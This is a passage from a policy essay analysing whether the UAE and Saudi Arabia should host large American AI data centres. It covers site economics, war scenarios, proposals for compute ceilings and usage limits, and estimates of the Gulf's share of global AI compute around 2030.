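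Doubling the price of electricity would cost the American site less, about $441 million, and losing the usual state tax breaks would cost $338 million. On these numbers, the price of energy matters less than how soon a builder can get it. This corrects the case made by supporters such as Soliman, who calls the Gulf's surplus of energy its decisive advantage.

A typical large project in the UAE takes about 22 months to go from approval to running its first chips, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Phillips-Robins and colleagues had far fewer projects to learn from outside the United States and have only moderate-to-low confidence in those estimates, so the two-month gap between the UAE and the United States is well within the error. They value the Emirati site at 3.5 per cent more than the American one, and American projects would have to speed up by nine months to overtake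 it, so the two-month gap can't account for most of the UAE's lead. Lower taxes may explain some of the rest.

A lead of 3.5 per cent is small. If customers paid 5 per cent more for computing, the value of a data centre would rise by about 8.5 per cent, wherever it stood. The baseline also leaves out the risk that a host government takes over the site. Even a 1 per cent annual chance of that adds up to about 11 per cent over twelve years, which would probably wipe out the UAE's advantage.

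The Gulf states can build quickly for political reasons. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first, while an American developer has to deal with utilities, grid operators, regulators, landowners and local governments. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that the UAE and Saudi Arabia could "override legislation overnight" if they needed to. The lack of checks that alarms critics is therefore part of the appeal for the companies. But projects can also move quickly under an elected government. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying and was running in well under two years.

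All these figures are for a Gulf at peace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also ran two scenarios for the war with Iran, with longer delays, higher construction costs and a yearly premium for war insurance.

| Scenario | Added delay in the UAE | Rise in construction costs | War insurance per year, as a share of capital spending | Value of the UAE site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% above the US; first of ten |
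| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% below the US |
| Long war | 12 months | 20% | 1% | 7.8% below the US; sixth of ten |

The construction costs in the table exclude chips and servers, which cost about the same everywhere. The other costs of war evidently matter as well as the delay, because an eighteen-month delay alone would leave the UAE in fourth place, higher than in the long war.

The insurance figures may be too low. One estimate the paper cites put the cost of covering $100 million of property in the Gulf after the fighting began at $5 million, five times the rate in the long-war scenario. But that was a mid-crisis price, and an owner might insure only part of a site.

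The first phase of Stargate UAE is a rough test of the 22-month estimate, and the later phases will be a harder one. The project was announced in May 2025, and 22 months from then is March 2027. If the first phase opens by the end of 2026, it will have beaten the estimate despite the war.

A model like this can show where a company would make the most money but not whether the site is a good idea for a government, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They want Washington to work with the Gulf states without relying on them too heavily, and most of their paper is about how democracies could build faster.

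### The answer on power

*Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh* (Soliman, 2025) argues that how the Gulf states are governed is the wrong question to start from. Soliman writes that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have already shown that they prefer American technology by working with American companies and investing in American AI infrastructure. If the US turned them away because it saw them through the "narrow lens of the democracy-versus-autocracy framework," he argues, China would quickly fill the gap. Egan made a similar point more cautiously. She said democracy can hardly be a condition of a deal, because the countries in question would never sign, and that it is better to look at where their interests match America's and where they don't.

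Both argue that a seller should judge a partner by its interests and conduct, and neither claims that anyone in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh can constrain the ruler. This is a good reply to anyone who would refuse to deal with autocracies at all, but few of the serious critics would. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would have allowed some building from the start, and Egan herself wanted the world's largest data centres to stay in the United States. Both sides accept some trade and disagree about how much, which Soliman's principle doesn't determine.

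Supporters' first answer to the danger is that Americans will run most of the machines. Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, put the share at about 80 per cent of the compute going to the UAE. That figure reflects how the two governments planned to divide the chips, so it is solid evidence of what they intend. The claim that an American operator could refuse the host government is a prediction. The argument also doesn't apply to Humain's own AI factories.

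Another argument is that the Gulf states and the Americans would depend on each other, a relationship Soliman calls "compute-for-alignment". The Gulf states tie themselves to American chips, software and security rules, the Americans gain capital and electricity, and both would lose if the relationship ended. Soliman answers the comparison with OPEC by arguing that a cloud company can move its work to another site, so losing a data centre would not be like losing an oil field. That would weaken a ruler's threat to switch off a campus, but only if other sites had spare chips, and earlier in the same primer Soliman describes compute as scarce.

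Egan called compute "sticky", meaning that customers are slow to leave a supplier once they have built around it. The supplier is also slow to leave, because it can't move its buildings. Each side therefore depends on the other, but which would concede in a dispute is a matter of judgement. The UAE's conduct in the war is evidence that it wants to stay close to Washington now, under its present ruler and with Iran as a common enemy.

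The last argument is that if Washington refused, these rulers would pursue the same plans with the same money but buy from someone else, and Washington would have less say. There is some evidence for this. When Washington moved towards more reporting and review for users of American clouds, Huawei's data centres in Riyadh gave Saudi buyers a ready alternative, according to War on the Rocks. But that example concerns ordinary cloud computing. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that only the United States can currently supply the best chips at scale, and Soliman himself calls the route through Beijing longer and more complex.

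This is slightly awkward for supporters. Better American chips lock the Gulf in more firmly, but they also make a refusal to sell more damaging to its ambitions. If China could not fill the gap for several years, a refusal would leave the rulers with much less compute during that time, which is what the critics want. Supporters can reply that China will catch up eventually and that the Gulf will remember who turned it away. The deals are then a bet that habits formed while America has the only good chips will outlast its lead, and there can't be much evidence about that yet.

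## The arguments for a ceiling and for a wider spread of compute

Many people who would accept AI data centres in the Gulf don't share the supporters' reasons. Some would allow them with a limit on how much compute the Gulf states can have or on what it can do. Others worry less about the Gulf than about one or two countries, or a few companies, holding nearly all the powerful AI, and they see a new centre of compute as a safeguard against that.

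### A limit on amount

*Global Compute and National Security* (2025) makes the fullest proposal for a limit. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Janet Egan's think tank, published it two months after the unveiling in Abu Dhabi. The paper recommends that the United States keep control of the world's largest AI clusters while American companies sell other countries "subfrontier" compute, meaning less than the most advanced work needs. If electricity ran short in the United States, it would allow frontier work abroad only in Australia and the United Kingdom. It cites Pine Gap as a precedent. The United States and Australia set up this top-secret site in the Australian outback by treaty in 1966 and still staff it together.

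CNAS classes the UAE and Saudi Arabia as non-democracies that could compete with the United States in compute. It asks what would happen if the UAE built enough to overtake the United States and no longer needed American help. CNAS proposes that the United States keep working with both countries, under safeguards that stop them from taking the lead. Washington would negotiate a separate agreement with each. The Emirati agreement would require strong physical and computer security, checks on who rents the machines, and measures to keep chips from reaching China. CNAS left the amount of compute for Saudi Arabia to later talks.

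A country that exceeded the ceiling would find it hard to hide the extra capacity. Satellite images show the largest sites, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues already estimate construction times partly from these images. Nearly all the chips come from a few American companies, which know what they have shipped. CNAS also wants chips that can confirm their location, which would help expose smuggling.

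It is less clear what "too much" would mean, because CNAS ties the limit to the American lead, and that limit rises quickly. By its figures, the compute used to train leading models doubles about every five and a half months, which is roughly a twentyfold increase in two years. If Washington held a Gulf state to a tenth of what the frontier uses, in two years that state would have twice what the frontier uses now. The ceiling could keep the United States far ahead, as intended, while the ruler had more AI every year for his police and army.

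A fixed cap on the number of chips would be a longer-lasting constraint. In 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy gave thresholds of this kind, at 400,000 and one million H100-equivalents. But AI developers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. CNAS estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months, so after two years a cluster could train a model that would once have taken eight times as many chips. Any cap would have to keep falling to remain as restrictive, and no host government is likely to agree to that in advance.

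### A limit on use

A campus could also stay within its size limit and still do work that Washington never meant to allow. Fort and Mulani (2025) concentrate on this risk in *AI Oases*. They favour the partnerships, partly because they think China would otherwise fill the gap, but they would attach conditions to how the campuses run. Outside auditors would inspect the sites regularly, developers would encrypt stored model weights, and operators would check the identity of any customer who rents a lot of compute.

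Fort and Mulani would apply these checks to the two governments as well as to Chinese customers. They say the new data centres could help to expand the UAE's video surveillance systems, Falcon Eye and Oyoon, and Absher, a Saudi government platform that reinforces men's control over women's movements. They write that the United States should keep "knowledge, oversight and veto power" over such uses. This would do more than CNAS's proposal to protect people living under these governments. But US officials would have to care enough about Saudi women to use the veto, and nothing they have said about the purpose of the deals suggests that they would.

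To catch breaches, they want Congress to create a special inspector general for international technology partnerships, modelled on the office that audited American reconstruction spending in Afghanistan. The inspector general could demand testimony and documents from contractors and foreign partners. An American subpoena would be easy to enforce against Oracle or Microsoft, but it would have little force in Abu Dhabi except as a hint that the United States might withhold the next shipment of chips.

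Even accurate documents can be misleading. CNAS notes that G42 had to give up its Chinese investments as part of its deal with Microsoft, and that they reportedly went to another fund controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun. G42 met the condition, but Sheikh Tahnoun apparently kept control of the investments.

The newest attempt to set a limit sorts data centres by workload, the kind of job they do. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that the useful question is which assets and workloads can go in which countries, and under what conditions. The Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, published the paper in August as the start of a project partly funded by Google's philanthropic arm. The paper sets no limits yet, but Brookings has promised a framework within nine months, or by about May 2027.

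Brookings lists four risks to weigh in the framework. Spies or saboteurs could gain access to the chips and model weights. Local law could force a company to hand over data or change how it operates. The host could gain leverage as American companies came to depend on its sites. An enemy could also attack the sites, which no agreement with the host can rule out. How serious each risk is depends on who operates the site, what runs there, and how closely the host's aims match America's.

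The obvious line is between training and inference. A company can train a model almost anywhere, so it loses little by training at home, but it has some reason to run the finished model near its users. Brookings would also treat inference for research as sensitive, since it goes into making the next model. A rule like this would keep new weights and methods away from the Gulf, which is what an American official would want from it. But it would still allow the use that threatens a Saudi dissident, because a government that wants to read everyone's messages needs inference and can use a finished model.

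CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* similarly warns that countries could use chips meant for civilian use to start military programmes or strengthen authoritarian rule. Such a breach would be hard to detect from outside, because the same chips can serve a bank and an interior ministry on the same day with no change visible by satellite. Only the operator's records would reveal it, and the Saudi state owns the operator of Humain's own AI factories.

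### Building more elsewhere

Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie, whose financial model ranked the UAE first for investors, propose a different kind of limit, in which democracies build so much compute, so quickly, that the world never comes to rely on the Gulf. These democracies would form a loose network, without a formal structure or agreement on every aspect of AI policy. Members would speed up approval of each other's investments, share rules for testing AI models, and perhaps get American chips on better terms than outsiders. The Biden administration's diffusion rule did something similar, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues would prefer to negotiate the terms with allies instead of imposing them.

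Among the proposed members, Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun and land. They could also provide much of the money, since Norway's sovereign wealth fund alone is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. The authors also make a safety argument that the other proposals lack. Autocracies tend to hide failures and punish people who report bad news, as the Soviet Union did before Chernobyl, and the authors expect the same habits to make accidents with powerful AI more likely.

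Under this plan a Gulf state makes no commitment that it could breach. If the plan failed, the Gulf's share of the world's compute would rise, and the data centres would already be built by the time anyone was sure of it. The plan also depends on allies that have so far been slow to build. In 2025 the European Union had less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute, and more than a year after it announced its programme of "Gigafactories", nobody had started building one. France is pursuing a data centre project worth more than $30 billion, which would put the machines in a democracy, but some of the money comes from MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, and would give an Emirati prince a stake in them.

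The existing coalition for securing the AI supply chain, the Trump administration's Pax Silica, is not limited to democracies. It included the UAE from the start, while the EU joined only in late June 2026. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes it as useful against Chinese pressure but shaped by American interests and a highly transactional administration. A coalition like this would do little to keep compute out of the Gulf.

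### More centres as a safeguard

All these proposals assume that it is good for the United States to stay ahead. People who want AI power spread more widely are less sure, and they start from how concentrated that power already is. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI compute in 2025 and China had 14 per cent. Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's total.

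*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recounts how, in June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The US government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. It later lifted both restrictions, but it had shown foreign governments that it could impose them at will.

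The fear behind this position is that AI could improve so fast that the first project to build AGI would decide, for a while, what happens to everyone else. That project could share its power or keep it. *AGI and World Government*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes this scenario and calls it speculative but plausible. Forethought's best guess in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* is that merging Western efforts into one would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though the group is very uncertain. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, suggests that having several projects would relieve quite a lot of the concern.

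These writers are concerned with who develops AI, while writers on "middle powers" come closer to the question of where it runs. The term has no settled meaning, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), but in discussions of AI it usually refers to advanced economies other than the United States and China. In *The Compute Hierarchy*, written for the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS, Ereli (2026) argues that inequality in AI is now about who can produce it rather than who can use it, and that middle powers have a narrowing path to becoming producers. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good* puts more of the blame on companies, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon control most of the cloud infrastructure that large-scale AI needs.

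*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, whose author lives in Britain and admits to some bias, gives the most complete list of reasons. One is that if the United States came to dominate the world and its political system then broke down, everyone would suffer. Strong middle powers would also mean more strong democracies, and these countries would have an interest in the United States staying democratic and keeping several AI companies in competition. They could try out different ways of governing a society with advanced AI, and perhaps press Washington and Beijing to slow down. One of the paper's recommendations is that middle powers host data centres for the leading AI companies in return for guaranteed access to the models, which is similar to what the UAE has been doing.

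The same essay warns that a world with more AI powers might be more prone to war and reckless racing, and that it would be harder to stop someone from making a biological weapon.

### What a Gulf centre would add

That list was written with liberal democracies such as Britain and Japan in mind, and only part of it applies to the Gulf. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would add to the number of AI powers, but neither is a democracy. They would probably like American AI companies to compete on price, but they have no obvious reason to care whether the United States stays democratic. They could in theory press for a slowdown, but few governments have more money staked on fast AI progress. The dangers of war and racing apply in full, and the region has just had a war.

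The argument about a single point of failure holds only if the new centre can act independently, and at present it mostly can't. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) describes the Gulf as a possible third major node of compute, after the United States and China, but one tied so closely to American firms that it would be a "force multiplier for US AI capacity". The institute means this as a recommendation, but it gives anyone who fears American dominance good reason to expect very little from the campuses.

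A country's independence in AI also depends on what exactly it has. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate activities on a country's territory from those its companies carry out elsewhere, and stress that neither by itself gives the government control. The order of June 2026 restricted models, not chips. A data centre in Abu Dhabi that relied on Mythos would have lost access to it like any other. With enough chips of its own, the UAE could have switched to an open-weight model, which would be weaker but which the US government could not withdraw. That would have given the UAE some independence, and *Sovereign AI* (2025) is probably right to treat sovereignty over AI as a matter of degree, spread across data, compute, models and norms.

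The more control a ruler has over a data centre, the more useful it is as a check on other states and the more dangerous it is to his own subjects. Where an American company runs the machines, he can do little against Washington, and someone on the site might refuse to help him spy on his subjects. With Humain's AI factories, he could hold out longer against American pressure, and nobody there is in a position to refuse him. A rival state can respond to a government that misuses AI with armies, sanctions or AI of its own, but a citizen of Riyadh has none of these and isn't protected by another country's data centre.

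Someone who wants power spread widely could reply that this is worth accepting. Saudis and Emiratis have no formal check on their rulers now, so they have less to lose than people elsewhere, and a world under one government would leave billions of people without a check. If a Gulf centre made that outcome even slightly less likely, it might do more good than harm. This reply is serious, but AI could still remove the informal limits on those rulers, such as their need for willing soldiers. The reply also needs a reason to put the extra centre in the Gulf, since Britain, Japan or India could provide the same protection against a single dominant power and have elections at home. The wish to spread compute therefore supports the Carnegie coalition more than the Abu Dhabi campus, unless the democracies turn out to be too slow to build one.

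The wish for more centres also conflicts with any enforced ceiling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines chips that report their location or can be switched off remotely, which are among the best ways to police a limit. These chips would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, control over everyone else's machines, and the paper predicts that importing countries will resist. A perfectly enforceable ceiling on the Gulf would therefore increase the concentration that people on this side fear.

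The table compares these two positions with those of the critics and the supporters. Few of the writers say what would change their minds, so the last column is inferred from their arguments.

| Position | Greatest fear | What it would permit | Finding that should change its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting is dangerous | A ruler nobody at home can check gains control of AI on a huge scale | Modest numbers of chips, with the largest sites kept out of the region | Advanced AI gives states only ordinary advantages, or outside controls hold for decades |
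| Build in the Gulf | The Gulf turns to China and America loses the market | Gigawatt campuses, mostly under American operators | China can't offer a real alternative for many years, or a host takes over an American-run site |
| Set a ceiling | America loses its lead or comes to depend on the Gulf | Compute below the frontier, or only certain workloads | Compute below the ceiling is enough to do the harm, or democracies can't build in time |
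| Spread compute widely | One or two states, or a few companies, dominate everyone else | New centres, the more independent the better | New centres stay dependent on the same suppliers, or cause more war and racing than they prevent |

A finding that advanced AI gives a decisive military advantage would affect several rows at once. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that it would then make sense for a great power to guard the technology closely, even from neutral countries. Supporters would have to accept much tighter limits on the Gulf than they do now. People who want AI spread widely would have more reason to fear a single winner, but anyone living next to one of the new centres would also have more reason to fear that centre.

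## How much of the world's AI compute the Gulf could hold

The Gulf has very little AI compute for now, though all four positions assume that it will have a great deal. The largest project in either country had probably not opened by late November 2026, and most of the capacity under debate exists only in announcements.

### What exists in late 2026

The best public record of Stargate UAE's progress is Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in a database that the research group compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements. On 23 November 2026, the entry listed the site as under construction, with no power running. Epoch AI expects the first two buildings, which make up the initial 200 MW, to open in December. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) also put the first phase's opening before the end of the year. But Epoch AI's latest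 detailed image, which is a year old, shows the two buildings partly finished and no clear sign of work on any others. G42 is unlikely to have opened the site without announcing it, so operating capacity is probably still zero.

Some chips may have arrived before the opening. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador in Washington discussed Nvidia chips shipped to the UAE, according to The National (2026).

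Saudi Arabia's large capacity targets are further in the future. Semafor reported that Humain planned to reach 6 GW by 2034, twice its current target for 2030. The company says its plan for more than 6 GW is on schedule despite the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

More is known about two smaller Saudi projects. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reported that Humain's 84 MW Nvidia programme would start in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027. According to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*, the 500 MW data centre that the two companies announced in November 2025 would be xAI's first major site outside the United States, but it rests on a framework agreement. Such agreements usually leave the binding contracts for later.

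The table gives the position at the end of November 2026, with the date of each piece of evidence.

| Project | Announced | Under construction | Supplied with chips | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW (May 2025) | 200 MW, partly built (November 2025) | Unclear; some chips had shipped to the UAE by May 2026 | 0 MW (November 2026) |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW (May 2025) | Nothing clearly visible beyond the first 200 MW (November 2025) | Unclear | 0 MW (November 2026) |
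| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 GW (May 2025) | Stargate UAE only, on the evidence so far | Unclear | 0 MW (November 2026) |
| Humain, all sites | 3 GW by 2030 (November 2026); over 6 GW by 2034 | At least 100 MW, at Oxagon (2026) | Unclear | Some, within the 467 MW of all Saudi data centres (early 2026) |
| Humain's Nvidia programme | 84 MW (October 2026) | First stage due in late 2026 | About 27,000 chips planned | No launch reported |
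| Humain and xAI | 500 MW (November 2025) | No start reported | No delivery reported | No launch reported |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some capacity two or three times. Stargate UAE is part of the 5 GW campus, and the smaller Saudi projects presumably count towards Humain's total. Without the overlaps, the two countries have announced about 11 GW. Construction has visibly started on at least 300 MW of that, or just under 3 per cent.

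Humain's chip orders show a similar gap. In November 2025 it said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, Hancock reported. Eleven months later, its new programme covered 27,000. Humain has other purchases under way, and the larger figure was a multi-year plan, since 600,000 chips would roughly fill the 1.9 GW it then planned for 2030. But that figure is still a poor guide to how many chips Humain will have in 2027.

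### Present shares, and why they differ

Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* based on customs records and, for China, domestic chip production. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. Europe has roughly 5 per cent of the world total, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI. The Gulf therefore shares about 13 per cent with Japan, India, Malaysia, Canada and the rest of the world.

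Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. All Saudi data centres together came to 467 MW, so a crude ceiling on the kingdom's share is 1.6 per cent, which assumes that they all did nothing but AI. Most of them surely do other things, so the real share must be well below that.

Published shares often disagree because some count chips by where they went, as customs records do, and others by who owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own over 70 per cent of global AI compute. That is almost the same as the American share by location, but largely by coincidence, since it includes chips those companies keep abroad and excludes chips in the United States that belong to anyone else.

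The two measures can assign a Gulf campus to different countries, and neither necessarily shows who uses the compute. An Amazon data centre in Riyadh is Saudi by location but American by ownership. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE and that OpenAI will use them, so both measures would count the compute as Emirati even though an American company would be using it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since customers can rent many of these systems remotely.

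China's share of the world's AI compute depends heavily on how it is measured. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, half the share that the location figures give the country. Smuggling may explain much of the difference, because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's stock. Europe 2031 puts China's share higher, at about 11.5 per cent, when measured by electricity, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work.

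Some power figures for AI sites count only the power that reaches the computers, while others include cooling and the rest of the building. Across the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, the computers account for 15.7 GW and the whole facilities for 20.4 GW, which is 30 per cent more. A campus advertised at 5 GW might therefore have less than 4 GW for its computers.

H100-equivalents compare chips by their highest rated speed at one kind of arithmetic, but Epoch AI warns that real performance depends on the job. For AI agents, memory and the links between chips matter too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6 times. A country that buys only the newest chips, as the Gulf states intend to, would be somewhat better placed to run agents than its share of H100-equivalents implies.

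### The ranking that put the UAE second

The largest errors come from counting planned machines together with working ones. In August 2025, The National (2025) reported a ranking by TRG Datacenters, a Texas data centre company, that placed the UAE second in the world for AI computing, behind the United States, and Saudi Arabia third. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, which contains the ranking, credited the UAE with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, more than 188,000 chips and 6.4 GW of power.

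These numbers cannot all describe the same working machines. Dividing 23.1 million H100-equivalents by 188,000 chips gives about 123 H100s per chip. The Nvidia chips that the UAE is buying are worth about 2.5 H100s each, so 188,000 of them would equal 470,000 H100s, about a fiftieth of what the ranking claimed. The power figure is also too high for 188,000 chips. It works out to 34 kilowatts per chip, but a chip and its share of the surrounding equipment need only 2 or 3.

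The total is also larger than the world's stock of AI compute at the time. Epoch AI estimates that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents made up about a quarter of all AI compute at the end of 2025, which implies about 20 million worldwide. TRG's figure for the UAE alone, from four months earlier, was higher.

TRG's data on 746 clusters came from Epoch AI, whose dataset includes both existing and planned clusters. The most likely explanation is that TRG included the future compute of sites like the Abu Dhabi campus in its totals but counted chips only for clusters with a recorded number. Saudi Arabia's entry has the same fault, since its figures work out to 133 H100s per chip.

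China came seventh, behind India, with 400,000 H100-equivalents. In a note that also uses Epoch AI's data, the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are a lower bound. The Fed left China out of its chart of planned clusters because so little is known about them. TRG in effect compared everything the Gulf had announced with the confirmed part of China's existing stock. The ranking is a fair guide to ambition, but citing it as evidence that the Gulf already rivals the great powers overstates the Gulf's current compute by about 22 million H100s.

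### What the plans would add up to

TrendForce, a market research firm, estimates that an Nvidia server with 72 of the chips intended for Stargate UAE draws about 140 kilowatts, according to Gulf Today (2025). That is about 2 kilowatts per chip, so the first 200 MW would hold about 100,000 chips, the full gigawatt 500,000 and the 5 GW campus 2.5 million. If the 5 GW includes cooling, the campus would hold about 1.9 million. Chavez's estimate of 100,000 chips for the first gigawatt is much closer to what the first 200 MW would hold.

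Epoch AI expects the first phase to provide 253,000 H100-equivalents and the full gigawatt, with better chips in the later buildings, to provide just over 2 million. If the first phase had opened at the end of 2025, it would have held about 1.3 per cent of the world's AI compute. But Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, and Epoch AI's more recent figures suggest a factor closer to 2.5. Even at the slower rate, the first phase would hold only about 0.5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2026.

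The full gigawatt would hold a slightly larger share, between 0.9 and 1.6 per cent depending on which growth rate continued, if it opened in January 2028, Epoch AI's median estimate. In October 2025, G42 itself expected to finish in three years, or by October 2028, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, a nine-month delay halves a site's share, so the Gulf states could build everything they have promised and still end up with a small share because they built it late.

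The timing beyond the first gigawatt is mostly guesswork. In October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and AMD, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The Straits Times reported that the war has since forced a redesign, and that Reuters could not determine how much time it would add.

The share of the world's AI compute that 5 GW or 11 GW would represent in 2030 depends mainly on how much everyone else builds. The table uses two world totals, a deliberately low 100 GW and Europe 2031's forecast of about 370 GW by 2031, which already assumes that chip production bottlenecks will slow growth sharply.

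| Gulf capacity | Share of 100 GW | Share of 370 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 GW (a fifth of all announced plans) | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 GW (the whole Abu Dhabi plan) | 5% | 1.4% |
| 8 GW (Abu Dhabi and Humain's 2030 target) | 8% | 2.2% |
| 11 GW (Abu Dhabi and Humain's 2034 plan) | 11% | 3.0% |

The bottom row overstates the Gulf's position because Humain does not plan to reach 6 GW until 2034. The announcements support at most 8 GW for 2030, and only if the whole Abu Dhabi plan is ready by then. Even a fifth of the planned capacity, 2.2 GW, would be more than seven times what builders have visibly started.

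The 100 GW column assumes that growth in the rest of the world slows abruptly. Europe 2031 estimates that power is growing about 2.2 times a year, and at that pace the world would pass 100 GW in 2027. A financial crash could prevent that. It would hurt the Gulf's plans too, but state-backed companies with oil money might keep building while private ones stopped. So a bust elsewhere is probably the Gulf's best chance of a large share.

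Europe 2031 expects all countries outside the United States, China and Europe to hold about 11 per cent of the world's compute by the end of the decade, which sets an upper limit on the Gulf's share. It lists nearly 24 GW of large projects in six of these countries, including 8.5 GW in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. If the two countries took the same proportion of the 11 per cent, they would hold about 4 per cent of the world's compute. This is probably an overestimate, because Europe 2031 also rates multi-gigawatt projects in these countries as riskier than those in the United States or Europe.

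A range of 1 to 4 per cent around 2030 therefore seems reasonable, with higher figures possible if the American boom collapses. That would be a large share for two countries with less than 1 per cent of the world's people, but far too little to rival the United States, for which Europe 2031 forecasts a bit less than 70 per cent.

### How large a share matters

Premise 1 of the hosting argument requires a "meaningful" share of the world's AI compute, and a few per cent could be meaningful for some purposes and trivial for others. Phillips-Robins and colleagues set the lowest threshold for influence abroad. They draw a comparison to OPEC and argue that a host could do real damage by withholding even a single-digit percentage.

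The 1973 oil shock provides some support for this. Late that year, Arab producers took roughly 7 per cent of the world's supply off the market, and the price about quadrupled within months. Buyers could not cut their use quickly, and nobody had much spare oil to sell them. Compute is similarly tight in 2026. Chip factories are running close to capacity, demand still exceeds supply, and there is no strategic reserve of compute to release in an emergency.

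But the supply of compute grows far faster than the supply of oil ever did. If the world lost 5 per cent of its compute while the total was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, new chips would make up the loss in about three weeks. At the growth rate Europe 2031 forecasts by 2031, about 25 per cent a year, it would take nearly three months. In 1973, a 7 per cent loss of oil production equalled about a year's normal growth. The new AI chips would already have buyers, though, so somebody would still go short.

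A compute embargo would also cost the host more than an oil embargo. Oil left in the ground can be sold later, but unused computing time can't, and the chips lose value whether or not they run. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW site brings in nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, switching off 5 GW would lose nearly $10 billion in revenue a month, though American companies would bear some of the loss.

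Control of AI compute could give a Gulf ruler more leverage over a single company than over the world. Suppose a developer has a tenth of the world's compute and is the only user of a Gulf site with 2 per cent of the world's total. If the site shut down, the developer would lose a fifth of its capacity and might have to turn customers away or pause a training run while its rivals carried on. The threat of a shutdown could well change how the company behaves, though the company would certainly ask Washington for help. A single-digit percentage of the world's compute can therefore give a Gulf ruler influence over the companies that depend on it for weeks or months, but is much less likely to provide the kind of lasting hold over other economies that OPEC has sometimes had.

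Building a leading AI model takes a great deal of compute in one place, or in a few places with fast links between them. The Gulf may struggle to keep up with the largest sites. Some already exceed 1 GW, and the size of the largest has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continues, the world's largest site will be well over 2 GW by the time Stargate UAE reaches 1 GW. A single site with the full 5 GW might have been the world's largest for a while, but that capacity will now probably be split across several sites.

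The UAE's share of the world's AI compute hardly matters for its government's power at home. The country has about 11 million residents, so 2 million H100-equivalents would be roughly one for every five or six people. The United States had about one for every 24 people at the end of 2025. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that tens of thousands of chips were enough for sophisticated intelligence analysis, and the first phase alone would have 100,000. The government may never get to use most of these chips, but if it did, residents would have reason to worry even if the chips made up only 1 per cent of the world's AI compute.

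Better software also lets the same chips do more, so the AI available to the Gulf's rulers could keep improving even if the Gulf's share of the world's AI compute fell every year.

### Which year counts

All these shares are for a particular date, and people who disagree about the Gulf often have different dates in mind. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update forecasts that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow AI development. Later that month the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Some of the 13-year gap is because the forecasts are for different milestones, and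 the rest is a disagreement about how fast AI will change the world.

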